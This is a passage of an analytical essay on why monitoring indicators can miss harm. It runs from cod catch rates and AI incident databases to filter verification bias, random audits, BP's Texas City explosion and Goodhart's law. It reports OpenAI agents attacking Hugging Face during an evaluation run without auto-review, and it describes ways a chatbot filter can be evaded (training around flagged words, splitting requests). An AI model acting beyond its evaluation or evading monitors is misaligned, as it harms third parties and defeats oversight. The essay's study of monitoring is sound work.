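Catch rates can understate a stock's decline even when the logbooks are accurate. If b is 0.3, the catch rate only halves when the stock loses 90% of its fish, because 0.1^0.3 is about 0.5. If the catch rate drops by 20%, a manager might assume that the stock has also dropped by 20%, when it has actually lost more than half its fish (0.8^(1/0.3) is about 0.48).

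Estimating b requires a measure of the stock that doesn't come from the logbooks. Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001), in *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, compared 297 series of catch rates with research surveys, in which scientists estimate abundance from their own trawls. They found that catch rates tended to stay high while stocks declined. The b of 0.3 used here is illustrative, not an estimate for northern cod.

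Cod is another case where research surveys show what the trawlers' catch rates hid. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* sorts survey tows by how much cod they brought up.

| Cod per survey tow | Share of tows in 1981 | Share of tows in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 kg | 76% | 97% |
| 100 to 500 kg | 22% | 2% |
| Over 500 kg | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |

Suppose the three kinds of tow bring up 20, 250 and 1,000 kilograms on average (invented weights). The average survey tow then drops from 85 to 39 kilograms, while a skipper who always finds a dense patch gets 1,000 kilograms in both years. After 1992, the share of dense tows fell to zero as well. If a fleet fishes only the dense patches, its catches stay high until the last patches are gone, so it gets no gradual warning.

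George Rose and David Kulka argued in 1999 that the cod crowded together as their numbers fell, which they called hyperaggregation, and that the boats followed them and the catch rate rose. The survey analysis instead finds no shift in where the cod lived and attributes the high catch rates to dense patches that had been there all along. If Rose and Kulka are right, the formula understates how misleading the catch rate can be, because with any positive b the catch rate falls when the stock falls.

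Fishermen closer to shore did see a decline. Their catch rates fell by 40% in traps and 75% in gillnets over the 12 years up to 1991, according to *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*. Traps and gillnets stay in one place and can't follow the fish, which probably explains much of the difference from the trawlers. The true decline may have been steeper, because fishermen were using larger traps and finer mesh and leaving their nets in the water longer. Inshore catch records were also incomplete, and unreported catches may have trebled by the late 1980s and early 1990s.

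Hamilton and Haedrich (1999) report that careful analysts, including Hutchings and Myers in 1994, concluded that overfishing alone best explained the collapse of the cod. Some people had hoped that unusually cold water had killed the cod or driven them away. Cold water may have helped the boats catch cod by concentrating the fish.

AI companies could misread their own review figures in the same way. A reviewer who searches the topics that produced harmful conversations last month may keep finding ten an hour while the number across the whole product rises or falls. The rate depends on the reviewer's skill at searching as well as on how much harm there is to find.

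### What a count of AI incidents measures

Public databases of AI incidents consist mostly of news reports, and the count can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with how dangerous the systems are. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, identify three factors in any raw count. One can write them as

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harm that gets recorded.

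If use of a product triples, the harm per use falls by almost half, and journalists become twice as likely to report a case, the number of reported cases more than triples even though each use has become safer.

The two best-known databases also count differently. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, which volunteers submit and editors check. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses a language model to pick incidents out of news articles, had 9,218. Its software groups articles in four-day windows, so a follow-up article a month later can count as a new incident. Both databases are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events reported in English than harm that is slow or spread thinly.

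To test their approach, Mengesha and colleagues compared the number of conversations in 2024 and 2025 in which American users turned to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and it encouraged them or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 10 |
| Separate individual cases among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
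| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation seeking support | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The 77 OECD entries came down to three cases once the researchers removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, one entry can represent a huge number of people. Its 12 entries for 2025 include six individual cases, three safety tests and three general reports. Two of the general reports raise the estimated number of harms from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. One of these two is a statement by OpenAI about its users, so a company can increase the count by a factor of thousands by publishing a figure about its own product.

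In the estimates in the lower half of the table, total harm rose while harm per conversation fell. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". Their simulation gives it a probability of 58.6%, compared with 9.8% for a rise in both exposure and harm per exposure, and the rest is undecided. This support is modest, and it depends on error ranges that the researchers describe as rough.

The estimated fall in harm per conversation also relies on data from the monitored party. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's own estimates of distressed users and its tests of how its models respond to them, and applied both to every chatbot. Even if other companies' chatbots had handled 30% of the conversations in 2025 and had not improved at all, the overall share of harmful responses would still have fallen from 60% to about 41%. A more serious doubt, which these figures cannot resolve, is whether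 OpenAI's tests reflect real conversations, since models can get worse over a long exchange.

Mengesha and colleagues expect comparisons between two years to be more reliable than the absolute numbers, because a constant bias cancels out. But the bias may have changed. Several suicides and lawsuits involving chatbots were in the news between 2024 and 2026, which probably made journalists and families quicker to connect later cases with a chatbot. As the fishing logbooks show, reporting can change quickly, and sometimes by far more than the harm itself.

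Mengesha and colleagues could not use the method to classify AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and nobody reports failed attempts.

### Who has to report incidents

Mandatory reporting would reduce the dependence on journalists, but the existing duties are narrow. Mengesha and colleagues describe them as of May 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
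|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, under a definition that leaves out many harms |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Much the same as in California |

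None of the EU, California and New York laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. In the EU, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, and nobody has to combine them. Under the California and New York laws, a chatbot conversation that slowly makes one person's delusions worse would not normally count as a reportable incident.

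The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July delays the European duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Incident reporting for those systems depends on their being classed as high-risk, so it will probably start later too. New York's law is still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

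When these duties start to produce reports, the first increase will be hard to interpret, for the same reason the ninefold rise in seabirds was. Regulators could make it easier by asking companies to report exposure with each count, and by auditing a random sample of their internal records, as the Australian authority does with hauls.

### Incidents that triggered no alert

A company can report only the incidents it has noticed. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 public incidents by how they came to light and found that 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no monitor in use at the time detected them and people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, often weeks or months later. In one of her examples, an Air Canada chatbot told a bereaved passenger he could claim a discount after his flight. No part of the system compared the chatbot's answers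 with the airline's policy, so nothing looked wrong until the passenger took the airline to a tribunal.

The 53% can't be read as the share of all AI failures that go unnoticed. Her sources are court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers and companies' published accounts. A failure that an alert catches within minutes seldom ends up in court, so the sample probably contains too many silent cases. But failures that nobody discovers can't be in the sample, which lowers the figure, and we don't know which effect is larger. Even without these problems, 19 silent cases out of 36 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 37% to 68%.

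The definitions cause difficulties too. Bajaj counts one of her six classes of failure as silent by definition, so part of the result follows from how she sorted the cases. Another of her opening examples is the British Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software in use since 1999, which few people would call AI. (Its errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local post offices, because auditors treated its records as the truth.)

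Her distinction between two reasons that failures went undetected is more useful than the percentage. Some failures went undetected because no available signal could have revealed them, and others because nobody had installed a known kind of monitor that would have. In several of her classes, she puts most failures in the second group. If she is right, operators could have caught many of these failures with existing tools, though it is easier to identify the missing monitor after a failure than before.

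### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents carried it out from 11 to 13 July, during a security evaluation. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May, and an alert followed on 27 June. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible.

OpenAI later reran a safeguard on recordings of the incident, so it must have kept at least those. Missing records were therefore not the main problem. OpenAI had records of the agents' actions, while Hugging Face could see only the activity on its own systems. Even so, Hugging Face went public first, and OpenAI did not link the attack to the agents until nine days after it began.

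The signs in May and the alert in June suggest that people failed to act on what they had, though this is easier to see now that everyone knows which alert mattered. A reviewer who dismisses any one flag from the chatbot filter in the first section will usually be right, because the filter raises 2,000 flags a week and fewer than 7% are real. The people who received the alert of 27 June bear more of the blame if it was one of three that month than if it was one of hundreds, in which case much of the fault lies with a monitor that produces so many false alarms.

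During the attack, the problem was that OpenAI had run the evaluation without auto-review, the safeguard it later tried on the recordings. If that replay is a fair guide, this was one of Bajaj's cases in which a known kind of monitor would have revealed the failure. The incident wasn't entirely silent, since there was an alert on 27 June, but it doesn't count as detected either, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after the victim had disclosed it.

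Judging by the dates alone, the people responsible for reading the alerts seem more at fault than the indicators, at least for the weeks before the attack. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish how many similar alerts it received between May and July, when someone first opened each one, and what that person decided to do.

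## Filters and the cases that are never reviewed

Even a complete record of alerts contains only the cases that raised one. Lawyers who search an archive by keyword have the same limitation, because they read only what the search returns. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how much relevant material one group of lawyers never saw.

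The archive held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, which a company was using to defend itself in a lawsuit. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later identified the case as a $237 million dispute over the construction of San Francisco's rapid transit system. The company searched with STAIRS, an IBM product that returned every document containing a given combination of words. IBM claimed that in its own studies the system could find 80% to 90% of the relevant documents.

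### Measuring what the lawyers missed

The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned the requests into searches, and the lawyers graded the results as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. The lawyers could request unlimited further searches. A request was complete only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, meaning he or she believed the searches had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

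To test this belief, Blair and Maron had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the archive were relevant, so a random sample would have contained very few. They sampled from near misses instead. If a successful search required the terms A, B, C and D, one group contained A, B and C but not D, another contained A, B and D but not C, and so on down to documents with only one of the four. A four-term search has 2⁴ − 2 = 14 such groups, which don't overlap. The lawyers graded the samples without knowing that these weren't ordinary search results.

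Blair and Maron used 11 of the requests to check their methods and measured the other 40. On average, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents, with a range from 3% to 79%. The 20% is an upper limit, because the researchers looked only among documents that nearly matched the searches and thought they might have found less than half of what the searches had missed. If they had found exactly half, the true figure would be about 11%.

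### Why the lawyers could not notice

On average, 79% of the documents a search returned were relevant. This share is called *precision*, and anyone who reads the results can estimate it. The detection rate, or *recall*, also depends on the documents that nobody reads. The lawyers could see that precision was high, but not that the detection rate was low.

Knowing the case well did not help the lawyers, who had worked on it from the beginning, or the paralegals, one of whom had helped set up the database. People are much better at recognising a document than at remembering that it exists. The lawyers easily graded the missed documents when shown them, and gave almost exactly the same grades when Blair and Maron sent them the documents again. On five requests, a lawyer also ran the searches and found 15% of the relevant documents, compared with 11% for the paralegal, a difference that chance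 could explain.

The missed documents also differed from the ones the lawyers found. One request concerned an accident, and the paralegals searched for that word together with the names of people and places. Critics of what had happened called it an accident, but those involved, who were perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The search therefore favoured documents by the accusers over those by the people they accused. In another case, the researchers found five different names for one piece of equipment, the last of them "air truck", and stopped only because they ran out of time after more than 40 hours of searching.

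According to Blair, the company had persuaded the city that it had better command of its documents, and this was one reason the city settled out of court. The test took place after the settlement.

The 20% figure should not be applied to AI filters, because STAIRS matched exact words, while a modern classifier can recognise many paraphrases. The figure also comes from a single archive, though Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on document search, replied that it was typical of working systems and even rather good. If he was right, many users of other systems were also missing most of the relevant documents, and they had no more reason to suspect it than the lawyers did.

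### Verification bias

Medical researchers use the term *verification bias* for the error that arises when only flagged cases are checked. It occurs when patients with a positive result on a cheap test go on to have the definitive test and most of the others do not.

In the chatbot example, the filter flags 2,000 of the million weekly conversations. Reviewers read all 2,000 and find 135 harmful ones. The 865 harmful conversations the filter missed are among the 998,000 that nobody read, so the provider doesn't know about any of them. If it calculates a detection rate from the harmful conversations it knows about, it gets 135/135, or 100%.

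Unlike the lawyers, these reviewers see low precision, since only 6.75% of the flags are real. They will probably complain about false alarms, and the provider may respond by making the filter less sensitive. The reviewers would then see fewer false alarms, but the filter would miss more real cases, which never reach them.

Reading a small sample of unflagged conversations, such as a random 1%, along with all the flagged ones does not solve the problem unless the provider also adjusts the calculation.

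| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 2,000 | 998,000 |
| Reviewed | 2,000 | 9,980 |
| Harmful among those reviewed | 135 | 9 |
| Harmful, scaled up to all conversations | 135 | 900 |

Counting only the reviewed conversations gives a detection rate of 135/144, or 94%. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes an early correction by Begg and Greenes, which takes the pattern of disease among the patients who had the definitive test and applies it to everyone with the same result on the cheap one. If F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, and a and b are the harmful shares that reviewers found in each group, the corrected detection rate is

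D = Fa / (Fa + Ub).

Here this is 135/(135 + 900), or 13%, close to the true 13.5%.

The correction works if the flag alone determines how likely a conversation is to be reviewed, but not if reviewers pick unflagged conversations for another reason, such as a user complaint. Suppose 2% of the unflagged conversations that users complain about are harmful. Applying that rate to all 998,000 unflagged conversations would give an estimate of nearly 20,000 missed harms, about 23 times the real number.

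### Scam accounts at Meta

In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe verification bias in a working product. They have published a framework, with software, that uses four levels of checks to decide whether an indicator can replace a slow or expensive outcome.

| Level | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Representativity | Whether the cases with a known outcome resemble the whole population |
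| Unit | Whether the indicator agrees with the outcome case by case |
| Estimate | Whether the indicator gives the right total or average |
| Domain | Whether the relationship holds across experiments, periods or places |

The domain level includes trial-level surrogacy. The representativity check comes first because the other checks can't be trusted if they use an unrepresentative sample.

An indicator can be unreliable for individual cases and still be useful in aggregate. Meta has a model that predicts customers' unpaid bills, which otherwise take more than 60 days to observe. The model was imprecise about individual cases, but its estimates of experiments' effects had an R² of 0.82 with the real effects and were in the right direction in 23 of 27 comparisons. Meta now uses it to judge whether a change helps or hurts, but not to measure the size of the effect.

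The result was less encouraging in the scam study, where Meta wanted to know what share of accounts on a messaging platform were running scams. Experts had judged about 42,000 of the more than one million accounts, but those accounts came from a review queue made up disproportionately of flagged content. The experts judged 31.9% of them to be scams. When Darmon and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the whole population on measured features, the estimate fell to 3.0%.

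Darmon and colleagues also tested three candidates to replace the experts: two language models and a larger group of less specialised people, which they call scaled human review. In the queue, the human reviewers agreed closely with the experts. After reweighting, their detection rate for scams was only 17.3%, compared with 31.6% and 30.1% for the language models. The candidates did well on the kinds of account that filled the queue and badly on the rest. Darmon and colleagues rejected all three, and Meta is now trying to combine several indicators.

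Darmon and colleagues altered the published figures to protect confidential data, and say that the relative sizes and the conclusions are unchanged. They describe the 3.0% prevalence as the best available estimate and "not ground truth". A few accounts had such large weights that the sample failed one of the framework's checks, so the true prevalence may be well above or below 3%. The detection rates depend on the same weights. The study is good evidence that figures from a review queue can be badly wrong for a platform as a whole, but much weaker evidence of how common scams are on this platform.

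### Random audits and their size

The chatbot's provider has to read some of the conversations that the filter passed, unless it has a second, independent record to compare with its flags. A random audit gives every unflagged conversation the same chance of being read. Of the 998,000 unflagged conversations, 865 are harmful, or about one in 1,150.

| Unflagged conversations reviewed | Harmful ones expected | Chance of finding none | Time at five minutes each |
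|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 42% | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 2.6 | 7% | 250 hours |
| 10,000 | 8.7 | 0.02% | 833 hours |
| 29,000 | 25 | almost zero | 2,417 hours |

An audit of 3,000 conversations is too small to measure how many harmful ones the filter misses. If reviewers find three, the estimate is about 1,000 missed in the week, with a 95% interval from roughly 200 to 2,900. If they find none, the provider can rule out only totals above about 1,000. A filter that missed 1,000 and caught 135 would have a detection rate of 12%, so finding nothing in an audit of this size doesn't show that the filter works.

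With 25 harmful conversations, the 95% interval runs from about 35% below the estimate to 48% above it. Finding that many takes about 29,000 reviews, more than a year's work for one person. The number of reviews depends on how rare the harm is and hardly at all on traffic, so a provider with a hundred times as many conversations would need the same 29,000. A smaller provider could review 3,000 conversations a week and combine the results from ten weeks, as long as the rate of missed harm stays fairly steady.

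Small audits are much better at discovering a kind of harm than at measuring it. An audit of 3,000 conversations has a 93% chance of finding at least one harmful one, and 855 of the 865 harmful conversations the filter missed come from cause B, the gradual reinforcement of false beliefs. A provider that had never thought of cause B would probably learn of it within a week. It could then plant similar conversations to measure how often the filter catches them.

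### Stratified sampling

Reviewers will find more harm if they read more of the conversations where harm is likely. Suppose long conversations make up 5% of unflagged conversations and contain 80% of the missed harm. The provider can draw separate random samples from long and short conversations, scale up each result to the size of its group, and add the results to estimate the total missed harm. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and its benefit depends on how the provider divides the reviews between the two groups.

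| How to spend 3,000 reviews | Harmful conversations found, on average | Standard error of the estimated 865 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.6 | 540 |
| 2,000 long, 1,000 short | 28 | 430 |
| 1,000 long, 2,000 short | 14 | 340 |

The plan that finds the most harm does not give the best estimate of the total. If reviewers read only 1,000 of the 948,100 short conversations, each harmful one they find adds about 950 to the estimate. Most of the time they would find none, and the provider could then rule out only totals above about 2,800 for that group. If the provider skipped the short conversations altogether, it would repeat what Blair and Maron did when they sampled only near misses. Their method found many missed documents with a manageable amount of reviewing, but it could give only an upper limit on the detection rate.

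### Reweighting a sample that already exists

When a provider knows how likely each conversation was to be reviewed, it can correct the sample by weighting. If reviewers read every flagged conversation and one in 100 of the others, each flagged conversation counts once and each of the others counts 100 times. These weights are correct by design. At Meta, nobody had designed the queue as a sample, so Darmon and colleagues had to estimate the weights from the accounts' features. For a case with features x, the weight is

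w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

where p(x) is how common such cases are in the whole population and q(x) is how common they are among the reviewed cases.

Weighting reviewed cases to represent all cases works only under two conditions. First, every kind of case must have some chance of review, because weights can only be applied to cases that were reviewed. If the chatbot's provider reviews only flagged conversations, no weighting can show how harmful the unflagged ones are. Second, reviewed and unreviewed cases with the same features must be equally likely to be harmful. This fails if long conversations are queued for review because users complained about them, since they are probably worse than other long conversations, and a model that uses only length can't correct for that.

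Even with correct weights, a sample can contain very little information. A standard measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which estimates how many equally weighted cases the sample is equivalent to. Suppose reviewers read all 2,000 flagged conversations and 100 random unflagged ones. Each of the 100 then stands for 9,980 conversations, and the effective sample size is about 100. The 2,000 reviews of flagged conversations add almost nothing to an estimate of how common harm is across the product. When the effective sample size is too low, Darmon and colleagues recommend labelling more cases of the kinds that are missing, limiting the claim to the population that the sample covers, or reporting a range under different assumptions.

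### Prediction-powered inference

A provider can also combine a small random audit with an indicator that covers everything. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the indicator's figure for all cases and corrects it by the error that reviewers find in the sample. If Y* is the indicator's verdict on a case (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and Y is the reviewers' verdict, the estimate is

θ = (mean of Y* over all N cases) + (mean of Y − Y* over the n reviewed cases).

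The chatbot's filter flags 0.20% of all conversations. Suppose a random sample of 30,000 conversations contains 66 that the filter flagged (0.22%), and reviewers judge 33 of the 30,000 to be harmful (0.11%). The estimated prevalence of harmful conversations is 0.20% + (0.11% − 0.22%) = 0.09%. The true figure is 0.10%.

The correction removes the filter's bias on average, but it adds uncertainty that depends on how often the filter and the reviewers disagree. This filter raises 1,865 false alarms and misses 865 harms, so it is wrong about 2,730 conversations in a million, although only 1,000 are harmful. With 30,000 reviews, the standard error of the combined estimate is about 300 harmful conversations per million. If the provider ignored the filter and used the reviewers' count alone, the standard error would be about 180. A better indicator, with 150 misses and 150 false alarms, would bring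 it down to about 100. For a rare harm, the basic method helps only if the indicator makes fewer mistakes than there are harmful cases. (A later version adjusts how much the indicator counts, which limits the damage from a poor one.)

Darmon and colleagues also prove that the correction can be worse than no correction when the sample is small. For this filter, with fewer than about 2,700 reviews, the raw flag count would usually be closer to the real number of harmful conversations than the corrected estimate, even though the raw count is twice the real number.

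The reviewed sample also has to represent the population. When Darmon and colleagues applied the method to the scaled human review of scams without first reweighting the queue, the estimate fell from 13.9% to 10.7%, still more than three times the reweighted expert figure. The formula corrects for differences between the indicator and the experts within the queue, so it can't correct for how the queue differs from the rest of the platform.

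### Reviewers who miss the harm

All these methods treat the reviewer's verdict as correct. Blair and Maron could do this because they defined a relevant document as one the lawyers found useful. But a reviewer can be wrong about whether a chatbot has reinforced a delusion, and can make the same mistake consistently.

Suppose reviewers recognise only one in five of the harmful conversations that the filter missed. An audit of 29,000 conversations would then find five instead of 25, and the provider would estimate about 170 missed harms. If the reviewers recognised all 135 harmful conversations that the filter flagged, its detection rate would appear to be 44%. A recognition rate of one in five has some precedent, since the human reviewers in Meta's study detected slightly under one in five of the scams that the experts would have identified, though recognising scam accounts is a different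 task.

Reviewers can also mark harmless conversations as harmful. If they do this to one in 1,000 harmless conversations, the same audit produces 29 false findings alongside the 25 real ones, and the estimate more than doubles. Correcting this error takes little work, because an expert has to reread only the 54 conversations that the reviewers marked. To correct for harm that the reviewers missed, the expert would have to reread a random sample of the thousands of conversations they passed, and harmful conversations would be rare in that sample, as they were in the original audit. Planting known cases among the reviewers' work takes less effort, but it has the same limits as planting them for a filter.

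Even reviewers who make no mistakes will miss harm that shows only across several conversations, if the audit gives them one at a time.

### Audits after the indicator takes over

A company might audit an indicator thoroughly, find that it works and then stop auditing it. Schultzberg shows how this can go wrong when the indicator is used to choose which outcomes to measure. In his example, a team tests product changes on real users only when the offline score moves by between −3.0 and +2.9 points. It releases changes with larger improvements and drops those with larger declines, both without a test. When the team set these limits, it had data on both score and outcome for all kinds of change, but from then on it has outcomes only for changes that fall between them.

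He proves that the team can't use data from the middle to determine how often the untested releases fail. Any failure rate between zero and 100% for those releases is consistent with the same results from the tested changes. The team can still fit a curve to the middle and extend it, but it can't check whether the extension is right.

He simulated a team that promises to keep harmful releases, those that don't improve the outcome for users, below 10%. Partway through, the relationship between the score and the outcome shifts, so that the benefit peaks when the true score rises by two points and shrinks with larger gains. The share of harmful releases rises to 31%. Monitoring the remaining tests detects the shift in only 1.7% of runs. If the team also tests a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise release untested, it detects the shift in 96% of runs, typically within three or four rounds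 of releases. The number of harmful releases after the shift falls from 59 to 23 per run.

These numbers depend on the kind of failure Schultzberg chose to simulate, and he leaves the best audit rate an open question. The audits don't have to delay releases, because the team can give a change to most users and withhold it from a small random group for comparison.

A safety filter leaves a similar gap, because nobody sees what would have happened in the conversations it blocks or reads the ones it allows. It would be unacceptable to let a random share of dangerous requests through to find out what the blocked conversations would have led to. Auditing the allowed conversations, which include all 865 missed harms, puts nobody in additional danger, because they take place whether or not anyone reads them afterwards.

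## Indicators that improve while harm grows

A provider that knows how much harm its filter misses can correct the filter's count of harm, as long as the count rises when harm rises. Correcting it is much harder when the count falls as harm grows, and people who rely on such a count may take credit for improving a product that is becoming more dangerous.

An indicator can improve while harm grows in three ways. The indicator and the harm may have different causes, as when the chatbot filter's count fell with dangerous requests while gradual harm rose. People may work to improve the indicator, or training may optimize a model for it, until it no longer reflects the harm. Or the harm itself may raise the indicator, as when users give a chatbot a thumbs-up for flattering them. A company that has only overlooked a cause can add an indicator for it, but if its own training is distorting the indicator,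 a replacement may soon become distorted too.

### Injury rates at the Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a processing unit when a distillation tower overfilled. Liquid hydrocarbons shot out of a vent stack, and a series of explosions followed. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, 15 workers died and 180 people were injured, many of them in or near work trailers beside the stack.

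BP judged safety at its refineries mainly by the personal injury rate, the number of injuries relative to hours worked. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, wrote in its 2007 final report that managers at one refinery reported a "best ever" rate to a visiting senior executive in July 2004. Other figures from that refinery were poor or getting worse.

| Measure at Texas City | Result |
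|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | "Best ever" in July 2004 |
| Leaks and other losses of containment per year | Up from 399 to 607 between 2002 and 2004 |
| Process-safety action items closed | Down from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004 |
| Time that equipment was fit to run | 79th of 82 US refineries in 2004 |

The improvement in the injury rate was probably real. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of BP's US refineries and found that personal safety had improved significantly. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and failed alarms, which can kill many people at once. Measures that reduce personal injuries, such as wearing seat belts, do not slow the corrosion of pipes.

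Suppose a refinery cuts its ordinary injuries from 30 a year to 20, while the yearly chance of an explosion that kills 15 people rises from 1% to 3%. Expected deaths from explosions triple, from 0.15 to 0.45 a year. But even at the higher risk, 97 years out of 100 pass without an explosion, and the records for those years show only the drop in injuries.

### How BP used the figures

BP executives considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because the injury rate had improved. The injury rate also counted towards bonuses, and BP raised the site's bonuses despite three deaths there in 2004. That August, the refinery's process safety manager told plant managers that serious process accidents were easy to ignore because they were rare.

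On 15 March 2005, a business plan for the refinery warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the head of the site told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

The warning is less remarkable than it sounds, because 23 workers had died at the site in the previous 30 years. Hindsight is also a problem, because other refineries may have had plans with equally serious warnings and no explosion, and nobody investigates those. The leak count is better evidence, since chance alone would almost never produce a rise from 399 leaks a year to 607. More complete reporting could explain part of the increase, as it did for seabirds in the fishing logbooks, but according to the same business plan, staff were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences".

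BP had a more relevant indicator than the one it relied on. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel concluded that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable, and had apparently not understood or accepted what its other data indicated. Under its charter, the panel was not to look for the cause of the accident, so its findings are about how BP managed risk. The panel also noted that other companies had used injury rates this way.

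The regulator also relied on injury rates. A Chemical Safety Board investigator said that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration concentrated its inspections on sites where those rates were high, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The agency had made only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005.

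### Counting leaks instead of injuries

After the explosion, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute and the United Steelworkers union to develop indicators of process safety. In 2010, the institute published Recommended Practice 754, which has four tiers of indicators.

| Tier | What a company counts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks with serious consequences |
| 2 | Smaller leaks |
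| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a process going beyond its safe limits |
| 4 | Whether people maintain the safeguards, for example by finishing inspections and training |

People disagree about whether leak counts predict disasters. Supporters argue that a refinery explosion usually starts with a leak, so leaks are much more closely linked to explosions than slips and falls are. Leaks are also far more common than explosions, so a company can see a trend before anyone dies.

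Serious leaks are still rare at any one site. If a refinery averages two a year and the true rate doubles to four, the next year's count still has a 24% chance of being two or fewer. The lower tiers have higher counts but are less closely related to the harm. A site can finish all its inspections on time without doing them well, and most small leaks may come from worn seals that have little to do with how a tower overfills during a restart.

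Records of disasters can't easily settle the question. If 100 refineries each have a one in 500 chance of a disaster every year, they will have about two in a decade. Trial-level surrogacy would require that refineries that reduced their leaks also reduced their risk of disaster, and two disasters are far too few to test this. Texas City supports the idea that leaks matter, but it is only one refinery, and people studied it because it exploded.

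Twenty years after the Texas City refinery explosion, the Chemical Safety Board still thought the industry had made significant advances, such as better siting of trailers, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*. Better siting protects people even if no one can predict the next explosion.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

At Texas City, bonuses may also have affected one of the better indicators. The process safety manager said that the share of action items closed had fallen since BP removed that measure from its bonus formula in 2003. Staff may have stopped doing the work once it no longer counted toward their bonuses, or they may have closed items too readily when closures did count.

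In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. In the version now known as Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four forms, which the monitoring examples in the table apply to the chatbot.

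| Form | Why the relationship fails | Monitoring example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the best score also picks lucky errors | The version with the fewest harmful conversations in testing was partly lucky |
| Extremal | The relationship does not hold at extreme values | A filter that worked on ordinary conversations is used on a model trained until it raises almost no flags |
| Causal | An intervention changes the indicator without changing the harm | The provider trains the chatbot to avoid words that the filter looks for |
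| Adversarial | Somebody with different goals responds to the measure | Users split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts |

Only the adversarial form needs a second party. The other three can happen to an honest company with honest users.

The regressional form is unavoidable with any imperfect measure. In the simplest model, the measure is the goal plus random noise. Suppose a provider tests 20 versions of its chatbot, which average 100 harmful conversations per 100,000. The true rates vary between versions with a standard deviation of 10, and the measurement noise also has a standard deviation of 10. On average, the version with the best score will show about 74 harmful conversations per 100,000, but its true rate will be about 87. That is still better than the average version, but by only half as much as it appears. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents,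 calls this the easiest form to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the apparent gain.

The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the relationship may hold over the whole observed range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that underestimates wind speeds beyond those it was built for. A gauge on the tower at Texas City had a similar weakness. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that just before the accident, the control system showed less than 8 feet of liquid when there were 158. Nobody was optimizing the reading, but optimization can also push conditions outside the range in which a good instrument is accurate.

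The causal form depends on where the provider intervenes. Suppose harmful conversations lead to complaints, and the provider tracks the number of complaints. If it makes the complaint button harder to find, the number falls but the harm stays the same. This can happen without dishonesty, since the provider might have redesigned the page for an unrelated reason. The provider might instead intervene on a shared cause. If long conversations produce both flags and harm, limiting their length may reduce both, but the number of flags then becomes a less reliable measure of the remaining harm.

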